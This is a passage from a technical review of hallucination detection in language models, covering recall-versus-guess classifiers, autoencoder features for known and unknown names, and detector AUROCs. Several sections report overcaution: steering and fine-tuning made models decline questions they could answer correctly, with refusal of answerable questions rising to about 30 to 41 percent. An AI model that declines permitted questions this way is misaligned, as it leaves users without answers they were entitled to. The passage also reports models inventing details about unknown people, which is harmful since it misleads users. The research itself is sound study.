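If the modes leave different traces, a program should be able to tell them apart. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network, with one layer of 50 neurons, on the causal tracing effects at the first and last tokens of the subject and the last token of the prompt. They used 750 examples of each class for training and 250 new ones of each for testing. The network's accuracy was 0.72 on GPT-2 XL, 0.78 on Llama 2 7B and 0.74 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

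Generic text was the easiest class to identify, but it doesn't matter for checking facts. On GPT-2 XL, the network identified 91% of generic text but only 55% of guesses. Without the generic examples, it classified 67% of the rest correctly.

Even that figure may be too high. The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts, so a random split would put different wordings of one fact in both the training and the test data. Exact recall also always involves famous subjects and rules of thumb always involve invented ones, so the network could do well by picking up how familiar a name is. It would also be slow as a detector. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so restoring three tokens at each layer takes 144 runs per prompt, while a probe needs one ordinary run.

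Someone could still use the classifier as a hallucination detector by flagging everything it does not label exact recall. On GPT-2 XL, this would flag 70 of the 250 exact-recall predictions, all of them correct, for a false alarm rate of 28% within that class. On Llama 2 7B, the rate would be 13%. The detection rate for falsehoods that the model recalled is unknown because the test contains none.

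### Why the correct answers are a problem

A prediction enters the exact-recall class only if it matches the stored answer. The recipe discards wrong predictions about famous subjects, however stable they are. This makes sense because Saynova and colleagues wanted to collect clean examples of recall. However, the reported accuracy doesn't measure whether the classifier catches errors made during recall, since a classifier that put every recalled falsehood in the exact-recall class would get the same score.

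Answering the question would require a dataset with examples in every cell of the earlier table of mode against truth, including an added row for rules of thumb.

| Mode | What PRISM contains | Correct answers needed | Wrong answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct answers only | Stable, true answers about famous subjects | Stable, false answers that the model learned in training |
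| Rule of thumb | Invented subjects, with no true answer | Obscure people who come from where their name suggests | Obscure people who come from somewhere else |
| Guess | Right and wrong answers together | Unstable answers that happen to be right | Unstable answers that are wrong |

Recalled falsehoods are the hardest examples to collect. Keeping the wrong predictions that PRISM discards would supply candidates, but a subject's fame shows only that the model probably knows something about it, not that it learned this particular error. If the model's training text is public, as Pythia's is, a researcher could search it for the false association. Exact-match grading can also mark correct answers wrong. GPT-2 XL's guess that Haydn Bendall is originally from "England" fails to match the stored answer, "Essex", although Essex is in England.

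Correct and wrong answers should be matched as closely as possible on relation and on the subject's fame, or the topic alone will predict the label. The tester can then compute a separate AUROC for each mode. A detector that responds only to mode would score 0.5 on the recalled answers, however well it separates the modes.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked the layer at which an answer first becomes the model's top prediction. Their main analysis uses only correct answers, because a wrong continuation of "The capital of USA is" may be a false fact ("New York") or no fact at all ("the best city in the world"), and it is unclear where the answer ends. For a separate comparison, they used Gemini 2.5 to pick out the false facts and mark their length. In correct answers, the first token of a longer answer emerged in later layers than a one-token answer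 did, but in wrong answers this gap disappeared. This hints that errors look different inside the model, but the result is an average over many answers, and a false fact such as "New York" could itself be a guess.

### Newer models and other kinds of answer

There seems to be no PRISM-style dataset for models newer than Llama 2, and the peak that marks exact recall may not carry over to them. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, early and middle MLPs played their usual role. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers mattered more, so a classifier trained on one family's traces would probably need retraining for another. This study, too, used only facts that the models completed correctly.

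Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, sorted text that Pythia models reproduce word for word from their training data. They call a passage a "guess" if its ending follows largely from its beginning, for instance through repetition, and "recall" otherwise. Image-style neural networks that read the models' attention weights distinguished guesses, recall and non-memorised text with an F1 of at least 89% for every class. But a word-for-word match shows only that the text was in the training data, not that it is true. The high F1 is also partly a result of how Dentan and colleagues chose their classes, since they compared 54 candidate schemes by how well the networks could learn them.

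Labels for multi-step reasoning usually describe the question rather than how the model answered it. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. Disabling the parts of the model most active in recall lowered accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the reasoning parts did roughly the reverse. With 30 questions in each group, 15% is four or five answers. One sample reasoning question, which a model can answer from memory, states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in.

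The closest work to labelling hypotheses as a mode of reasoning is *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026). They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which covered deduction, generalising from examples, and abduction, where the model picks the hypothesis that better explains two observations. A probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states distinguished the three with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed everything that the source benchmark, number of options and response length could predict, and they concluded that the probe had detected only the task's format.

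The conclusion is too strong. Each mode came from a single benchmark, so removing the effect of the benchmark also removes the effect of the mode. After that step, the three groups have practically the same average hidden state, and a linear probe can't separate them whether or not the model reasons differently in each. The experiment does establish that this data can't separate mode from format. The same doubt applies to PRISM, whose four classes also come from four different procedures.

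Choosing between two hypotheses is very different from proposing one. No published dataset appears to label open-ended hypotheses by the process that produced them.

Outsiders can't read the internals of the newest models, but they can ask a model whether it remembers an answer. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models 1,300 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model had to state the outcome only if it remembered the event, and otherwise leave it blank. Each response received one of four grades: wrong, right with errors in the supporting details, fully right, or no memory. Unlike PRISM, this scheme keeps wrong answers that the model says it remembers. Still, a model's report that it remembers something is weak evidence that it does, and with only two possible outcomes a made-up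 memory will often be right. The grading is also lenient. The grader's instructions excuse dates that are off by days, although the paper's opening example of a faulty memory is an awards ceremony dated a week late.

Bhaskara and colleagues also asked models for forecasts on markets due to close from September 2026 onwards. The models can't have memorised those outcomes, so their answers must be conjectures and can be labelled as such without further work. No outcomes existed when the study was done, so the forecasts could only be compared with market prices. Some of those markets should have closed by now.

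## Features that signal whether a model recognises a name

PRISM used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether a model knows a subject. Hidden states could give a more direct estimate if they differ between names the model learned about in training and names it did not. Researchers have found such a difference in several models, and in some of them it affects whether the model answers or declines. The difference is a much weaker sign of whether the answer is true.

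### Sparse autoencoders

A hidden state holds many pieces of information at once, and each of its numbers usually contributes to several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state x as a sum of simpler parts, called features:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as x, that represents one feature. The activation a in front of it measures how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises activations above zero, so only a few of the thousands of features are active on any one token. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so researchers work out what each one represents by reading passages where it is active. They test its effect by steering, which means adding a multiple α of d to the hidden state and letting the model continue.

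### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders on Google's open-weight models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

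For each feature they computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

separation = (share of unknown names where the feature is active) − (share of known names where it is active)

To find features of known names, they reversed the sign of the score. They kept the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, which rules out features that work only for one type, such as basketball players. In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting known-name feature is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature is active on the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

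Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the known-name feature on 6%, 22% and 13%. The unknown-name feature was active more often in all three models, as it should be, but it missed 47% of the songs in Gemma 2 2B. Some new titles may match older songs or common phrases, which would explain some of the misses.

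Steering shows that these features can control refusals. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which declined to answer some of them without steering.

- Raising the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every question. It also made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player.
- Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.
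- Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, though, it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and raising the known-name feature in Llama did not reduce refusals.

The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by blocking factual recall. Increasing its activation reduced the attention that later layers pay to the name, which recall depends on. This reduction was significantly larger than for nine of ten randomly chosen features in Gemma 2 2B, all ten in Llama, and only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B, although another unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B did better.

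Ferrando and colleagues chose α so that the added steering vector was about twice as large as the hidden state. Their experiment therefore shows what the features can do when strongly amplified, but not how much they do at their normal strength. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) treats that as a separate question in its audit of the same two features, in layers 13 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

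Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder. This method lets them trace which features strengthen or suppress others on a given prompt.

In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model towards declining to answer. Features for unfamiliar names add to this push. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, allowing the model to answer. Without the chat format, the model guesses. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball", although it has no information about Batkin.

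Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features on individual questions.

| Question | Unchanged model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Raise "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Lower "known answer" features | Sometimes gives an evasive word such as "Hypothetical" |
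| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Raise "unknown name" features | Still does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Raise "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Lower "known answer" features a lot | Declines |

Most of these results fit the account, but the result of raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question does not. Lindsey and colleagues had to use changes that were large compared with the features' normal activations, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report results for individual prompts rather than rates, and say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

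Other models may not decline by default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each reply, they compared the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of a refusal. The parts of the model that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that push towards declining, which are often too weak to change the outcome. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions, and the figure ranged from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

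This looks like the reverse of the Haiku mechanism, though the methods are so different that the two studies may describe different parts of a similar process. At moderate settings, strengthening the parts involved in declining to answer reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%.

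### A familiar name and an unknown fact

This mechanism failed when Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the features that would have made it decline to answer. A famous deep learning paper was then a sensible guess.

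Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson. Batson co-authored the Anthropic study, so he does have papers, but the model did not recognise his name strongly enough to guess at one. A detector that accepted answers whenever the model recognised the name would accept the false answer about Karpathy.

Weak activation of these features may be a usable warning, since they were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan. One pair of prompts is not enough to establish whether this holds in general.

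If a prompt starts with a name, a score that uses only the hidden state at the end of the name cannot depend on the question that follows, because a hidden state can contain information only from its own token and earlier ones. The score would be the same for "LeBron James plays the sport of" and "LeBron James's first school teacher was", although a model is far more likely to know the sport. A detector has to read a later token to tell these prompts apart.

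In the Gemma study, Wikidata gave up to six facts for each film: director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast. A film counted as known if the model got two of them right, so the model could be wrong about as many as four facts for a known film. The known-name feature is supposed to be active on such a film, so it would not help find those errors.

### Scoring the features against the truth

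Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature, different from the pair above, that predicts wrong answers. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, and the questions about films, cities and songs. They excluded refusals, and left out basketball players because the model declined nearly all questions about them. On training questions, they picked the feature whose activation just before the answer differed most reliably between correct and wrong answers. This feature is also active on text about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

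The detector had an AUROC of 0.732 and an F1 of 0.72 on test questions. Ferrando and colleagues report no other detector on these questions, not even the model's own token probabilities, so the only baseline is chance. The F1 is hard to interpret without the model's error rate. If wrong answers are the positive class, flagging every answer would also give an F1 of 0.72 on a model that is wrong 56% of the time. A small model asked for the elevation of cities and the running time of films could easily be wrong that often.

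The separation score allows a rough comparison with the name features. For a detector that uses only whether a feature is active, the AUROC is (1 + separation)/2. A feature would therefore have an AUROC of 0.73 if it were active on, for example, 63% of wrong answers and 17% of correct ones. Ferrando and colleagues describe their name features as active almost exclusively on one kind of name, which would be a much larger separation.

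Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both abilities in the same models, using probes on hidden states instead of autoencoder features. He asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, who each of 126 athletes was. A third were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented. Each model answered five times per name, and a famous athlete counts as correct in the table only if an AI judge accepted all five answers under a lenient rubric.

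| Model size (parameters) | Famous vs invented names, AUROC | Famous athletes correct, of 42 | Correct vs wrong on famous athletes, AUROC | Same, with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 24 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 33 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

All four models separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the smallest gets only six of the famous athletes right. Under a stricter judge, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19. Brzezinka reports the best layer for each model, and with so few names some layer will look good by luck, so the last column gives results on meaningless labels for comparison. In two of the four models, the probe did worse at finding wrong answers than it did on these labels. The largest model's score of 0.93 is more promising, but it depends on only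 nine athletes with wrong answers, and Brzezinka calls it suggestive.

The Bielik models also made almost no use of the familiarity signal. Two thirds of their 2,520 answers were about obscure or invented athletes, yet only two answers were refusals and one was hedged. A detector based on name recognition would be very useful for such a model because it would flag the invented biographies. It would add much less for a model like Haiku, which already declines when it doesn't recognise a name, as in the earlier birthday example.

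Newer models still output false claims to recognise a specific person. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14% to 20% of invented names. These rates are based on the models' own answers. An internal feature might be more or less accurate, but outsiders can't check that on closed models.

### Later tests of autoencoder features as error detectors

Several later papers build error detectors from many autoencoder features at once. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for answers based on a supplied document. *HalluSAE* (2026) selects features by how directly they push the model towards a right or a wrong answer, and argues that such features are easier to interpret than raw hidden states.

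Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested this approach on Gemma 3 1B and 4B with eight multiple-choice datasets on subjects including common sense, science and medicine. Classifiers using up to 1,000 features at the end of the prompt had an average AUROC of 0.715 for telling wrong answers from correct ones. This is close to the Ferrando figure, although the models and questions are different. An adapted version of the *HalluSAE* method reached 0.775 with 100 selected features and 0.761 with 100 random ones, so selection added very little. Information about errors seems to be spread across many features rather than concentrated in a small set.

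They also checked whether the features respond to the format of the test, such as the letter of the correct option or the order of the options. A feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four checks. If the checks were independent, 59% of all features would fail, but 679 of the 711 features in the adapted detector (95.5%) did. A detector that relies on such features may do worse when the format changes.

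Changing the features rarely corrected a wrong answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues altered features that had passed their checks, making the changes in the text of the question and options, and 0.19% of attempts on wrong answers succeeded, compared with 0.06% for random features. These features can predict errors moderately well without causing them. A multiple-choice test that forces the model to pick a letter also can't show whether a name feature would have prevented the error by making the model decline to answer.

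A better signal would depend on both the subject and the relation, such as Karpathy and the papers he wrote. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) reports linear features that indicate whether the model will recall the correct fact for a given subject and relation. The signal appears early in training, is strongest in the middle layers and persists under small formatting changes. Unlike a feature for LeBron James's name alone, it could in principle separate a fact the model knows about him from one it doesn't.

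## Wrong answers produced by the same process as right ones

Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write, apparently because it recognised his name and guessed. Cheang and colleagues collected more than a thousand errors that depend on the subject of the question and found that detectors mostly could not tell them from correct answers. The work first came out in October 2025, and a revised version appeared in July 2026 in the findings of the ACL, a language research conference.

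### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

The 12,293 prompts cover four facts about people: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Each fact has one template, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". Cheang and colleagues wanted facts with a single checkable answer, so they left out places, where a model might give a city, a state or a country. They also left out citizenship, which a model can often guess from the person's name. Obama's birthplace, which they use to illustrate the idea, is therefore not one of the tested prompts.

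Two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed every prompt. A program extracted the name or date from each completion and compared it with the one in Wikidata. When the two did not match, a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged whether they meant the same thing.

Next they measured how far each wrong answer depended on the person in the prompt. They ran the model again with attention from the person's name blocked, a form of the attention knockout described earlier, and compared its output probabilities with the original ones. The measure of the change is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

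JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is the model's probabilities when the name is available, and Q is its probabilities when the name is blocked. The divergence is zero if blocking the name doesn't change these probabilities, and it grows as the model moves probability to other tokens. A model that gives the same common first name for everybody's father would score close to zero.

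A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its shift is larger than the average shift over all the correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. These are called associated and unassociated errors below.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Error rate | 71% | 73% |
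| Associated share of errors | 16% | 14% |

### Comparisons inside the model

If hidden states reflected truth, they should be similar for the two kinds of error and different for correct answers. If they reflected factual recall, they should be similar for associated errors and correct answers. Cheang and colleagues compared the three groups at the person's name, at the last token of the prompt, and along the route between them.

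Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in the first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, measured the norm (vector length) of the hidden state at the name. In LLaMA, the average norm for associated errors was 0.99 times that for correct answers. For unassociated errors, the ratio was 0.96 at the first layer and about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. Their explanation is that training fits the weights to names that appear often in the training data, so a familiar name produces a stronger response in the feed-forward steps. But a 5% gap between group averages is too small to be of much use for judging a single answer.

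The difference is clearer in the update that attention carries from the name to the last token. In the middle layers, this update was large for correct answers and associated errors, and much smaller for unassociated errors. Corrupting the name's hidden states, or blocking attention over five layers at a time, also changed the output a lot in the first two groups and much less in the third.

Within each of the three groups, hidden states at the last token started with a cosine similarity near 0.9, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. This makes sense if little information about the person reaches the last token in an unassociated error, leaving mostly the shared wording of the template.

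They also computed silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how much closer each point lies to its own group than to the other group. In LLaMA the score was 0.40 for unassociated errors against correct answers, and 0.002 for associated errors against correct answers. A score near zero does not rule out a usable difference, because the score averages over thousands of numbers in a hidden state, while a probe needs only one direction in which the groups differ. The detection test is therefore better evidence.

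### How the detectors did

Three of the detectors are probes on internal states. The other three use, respectively, the probability of the answer, the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, and the agreement among five answers sampled from the model. Cheang and colleagues trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

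| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
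| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

(For Mistral, the paper's appendix gives different figures for two rows: 0.59 and 0.89 for the name, and 0.57 and 0.81 for page views. The pattern is the same.)

Every detector does far better on unassociated errors than on associated ones. For LLaMA, page views, which measure how often people look someone up, reach 0.87 on unassociated errors without access to the model or its answer. The best probe reaches 0.93, only 0.06 higher. On associated errors, page views and answer probability do no better than chance.

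The best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is clearly above chance. The first version of the paper concluded that these errors leave "no internal cues", which is inconsistent with its own results. The revised wording, "limited internal cues", is fair.

The last-token probe is a poor detector of associated errors. At a cut-off of 0.9, it caught 43% of them and flagged 23% of correct answers. On LLaMA's full set of answers, it would flag about 800 correct answers and catch about 600 associated errors. At the same cut-off, the probe for unassociated errors caught 84% of those errors and flagged under 4% of correct answers.

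### Training the model to decline

Instead of using a detector, a developer might train the model to decline when it would otherwise be wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 errors of one kind, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. They then tested each model on 200 new answers from each group.

After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of the prompts that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The model had learned to decline when it lacked information about the person, but not to distinguish false associations from facts. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of the prompts that had produced associated errors and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones.

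If the first set of rates held across all 12,293 prompts, LLaMA would answer about 4,800, and its error rate on the questions it answers would fall from 71% to 49%. But it would also decline about 1,000 questions it used to get right. Associated errors would make up 43% of the remaining errors, up from 16%, much as in the earlier birthday example.

### Popular subjects

The mix of errors depends heavily on how well known the subject is. Cheang and colleagues divided the people in LLaMA's prompts into three groups by page views. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Well-known subjects get far fewer wrong answers, but a much larger share of those errors comes from learned associations.

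Two later papers suggest that page views are a decent proxy for how familiar a name is to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a mean rank correlation of 0.70 (range 0.51 to 0.85) between page views and the probability that each of 22 models gave to the names themselves. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between page views and models' knowledge of facts about a subject, using a small set of 78 questions.

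The second of these papers also helps explain why models make errors even about famous subjects. A subject's prominence helped models a lot with its name but only a little with dates, as one would expect if each fact must itself appear often enough in the training text. Models answered 37% to 47% of questions about founding years incorrectly, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals.

Frequent associations can also push a model towards a wrong answer. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested this by further training three small models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared several facts, and the researchers varied how often the training text linked one shared fact to one of them. The more often the text made this link, the more the fact later biased the models towards that person, although it was equally true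 of both. The effect was strong in Ministral 3 and weak in Llama 3.2.

The effect of popularity varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of entries a subject has in Wikidata. The share of correct statements rose with popularity from 37% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2, but stayed between 43% and 46% for Llama 4 Scout. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) tested whether popularity predicts which wrong answers a model repeats each time it is asked, and found an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. A simple account in which famous subjects produce the repeated errors would predict an AUROC above 0.5, although repeating an answer is not the same as depending on an association.

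### The mixture rule

A test that reports one AUROC for all errors hides these differences, and simple arithmetic shows how. The AUROC compares random wrong answers with random correct ones, and picking a random wrong answer is the same as first picking its type, with a probability equal to that type's share of the errors, and then picking an answer of that type. So, for one fixed score and one set of correct answers,

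AUROC = w_A · AUROC_A + w_U · AUROC_U

Here w_A and w_U are the shares of errors that are associated and unassociated, which add up to 1, and AUROC_A and AUROC_U are the AUROCs for each type of error against the same correct answers. Ties split in the same way. Darshan and colleagues give the same formula for errors sorted by whether the model repeats them.

For LLaMA the shares are 16% and 84%. With the best probe's figures, the average is

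0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89

The detector does little to identify one in six errors, although the 0.89 alone would make it seem good at finding errors. It would look even better on a test set with fewer associated errors.

The 0.89 is illustrative rather than measured, because the 0.69 and the 0.93 come from two separately trained probes and a product would have to use one. When Cheang and colleagues trained a single probe on a mixture of both kinds of error, AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. If its AUROC on associated errors were still 0.69, the overall figure would be about 0.78. Answer probability needs no training, so the rule applies to it directly, apart from sampling noise, and gives 0.80.

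Among the most popular subjects, 14 of every 48 errors are associated, so the weights become 29% and 71%. The average for the two probes is then

0.29 × 0.69 + 0.71 × 0.93 = 0.86

and for answer probability it is 0.75. These figures assume that each type of error is as easy to detect for popular people as for everyone else, which is doubtful. Part of what makes unassociated errors easy to spot is that most of them concern obscure people, while most correct answers concern better-known ones. Among popular people that clue largely disappears, so 0.86 is probably too high.

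Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, study the general case, in which a change in the mix of questions changes the correct answers as well as the wrong ones. The simple mixture rule holds only when the correct answers stay the same, and an AUROC also compares wrong answers from one group with correct answers from another. They examined 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 answers by the model Stable LM 2 12B to four benchmarks. In 66 comparisons between two scores, the score with the higher AUROC on every benchmark had the lower AUROC on some mixture of the four.

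### The ceiling on mode detection

The counts also show how well a detector could do if it identified the processing mode perfectly. If we assume for now that the model recalled every correct answer, this detector would flag all the unassociated errors and nothing else.

| LLaMA-3-8B | All subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 11% | 14% |
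| Unassociated errors | 60% | 34% |
| Errors that a perfect mode detector catches | 84% | 71% |
| Error rate among the answers it passes | 29% | 21% |
| Its AUROC | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Such a detector never raises a false alarm, and its AUROC of 0.92 would look excellent. But 29% of the answers it passes are wrong, because it removes the guesses and leaves 1,406 false associations alongside 3,506 facts. For popular subjects, it misses 29% of the errors. Only a signal that differs between true and false associations could catch the remaining errors.

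### Doubts about the labels

The assumption that every correct answer was recalled is hard to reconcile with the labelling rule. The threshold is the average shift among correct answers, so unless all their shifts are equal, some must fall below it. The rule would have put those answers in the unassociated group if they had been wrong. Cheang and colleagues sort only the wrong answers, so the number of correct answers below the threshold is unknown.

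The share of correct answers below the threshold could be large. If it were half, a detector that followed the labelling rule exactly would still catch 84% of the errors, but its false alarm rate would be 50% and its AUROC would be 0.67 instead of 0.92. Among popular subjects, the detector would flag 26 correct answers for every 34 errors.

Few of those correct answers are likely to be lucky guesses, because birthdays are hard to guess. More probably, the model has stored the fact weakly, so blocking the name changes the output only somewhat. Some wrong answers just below the threshold presumably come from weak false associations too. The rule counts these as unassociated, so the true share of errors with some learned basis is probably above 16%, and the ceiling on mode detection is probably below 84%.

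The threshold also affects the 0.69. An error counts as associated only if its shift is larger than the average correct answer's. Suppose again that half of the correct answers lie above this threshold. Flagging every answer above it would catch all the associated errors along with half of the correct answers, for an AUROC of 0.75. This crude rule would beat every detector in the table only because of how the experimenters selected the errors. So part of the best probe's 0.69 may come from detecting an unusually strong dependence on the name rather than falsehood.

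Grading can also err in the opposite direction, by marking a true answer wrong. Elizabeth Taylor married seven men, and if the reference answer lists only one of them, a model that names another is marked wrong. This case would look exactly like factual recall because the model did recall a fact. By the mixture rule, if a fifth of the associated errors were really correct answers that no detector could tell from other correct answers, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.74 would score 0.69.

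"Associated" also covers more than recalled falsehoods. A rule of thumb based on the name, such as giving a Japanese first name for the father of someone with a Japanese surname, can produce a large shift, so the measure does not distinguish such rules from a learned association with that particular person.

### Overlap between the labels and the measurements

Some of the internal comparisons are partly circular. Cheang and colleagues labelled the errors by blocking attention from the name, so weaker attention from the name is expected in unassociated errors. They acknowledge this and offer their experiments on the hidden states of the name and of the last token as independent confirmation.

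Corrupting the name's hidden states does not provide very independent confirmation, because it disturbs the same flow of information that the labelling blocked. In all four templates, only the word "is" follows the name, so everything the model uses about the person has to pass through attention from the name to the end of the prompt.

Darshan and colleagues had a similar problem, and their controls give an idea of its size. They sorted errors into two groups by how far three sampled answers agreed, then tested a detector that measures disagreement between the same answers. The gap in AUROC between the groups was 0.35 to 0.46. With the same groups but measures that did not reuse the sorting calculation, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, though it remained positive in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

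The detection table already contains the best control for Cheang and colleagues' main result. Page views don't depend on the model's attention, yet they show a gap of 0.39 between the two kinds of error in LLaMA, and answer probability shows a gap of 0.37. The overlap between labels and measurements may well exaggerate the difference in the attention rows, but it can't explain the whole difference.

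### Larger models and other kinds of question

Both models are small by current standards, and they got most of these questions wrong. A larger model will have fewer gaps in its knowledge, so the proportions of the three groups should change. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet without a reasoning step they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but retrieval rates often differed by more than 25 points.

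In such models, a lack of information about the person is a much less common cause of errors. It is hard to say whether a failed retrieval would look like an associated or an unassociated error inside the model, because sorting errors this way requires access to the weights.

A large share of a Claude model's errors seem to have causes other than missing facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested the model on ScientistQA, where it had to choose which of two scientists fits a description, and separately tested whether it knew the deciding facts. In one setting, labelled Claude-low, the model knew both deciding facts for 76% of the questions and still picked the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. A detector that checks whether the model has the relevant knowledge would miss these errors.

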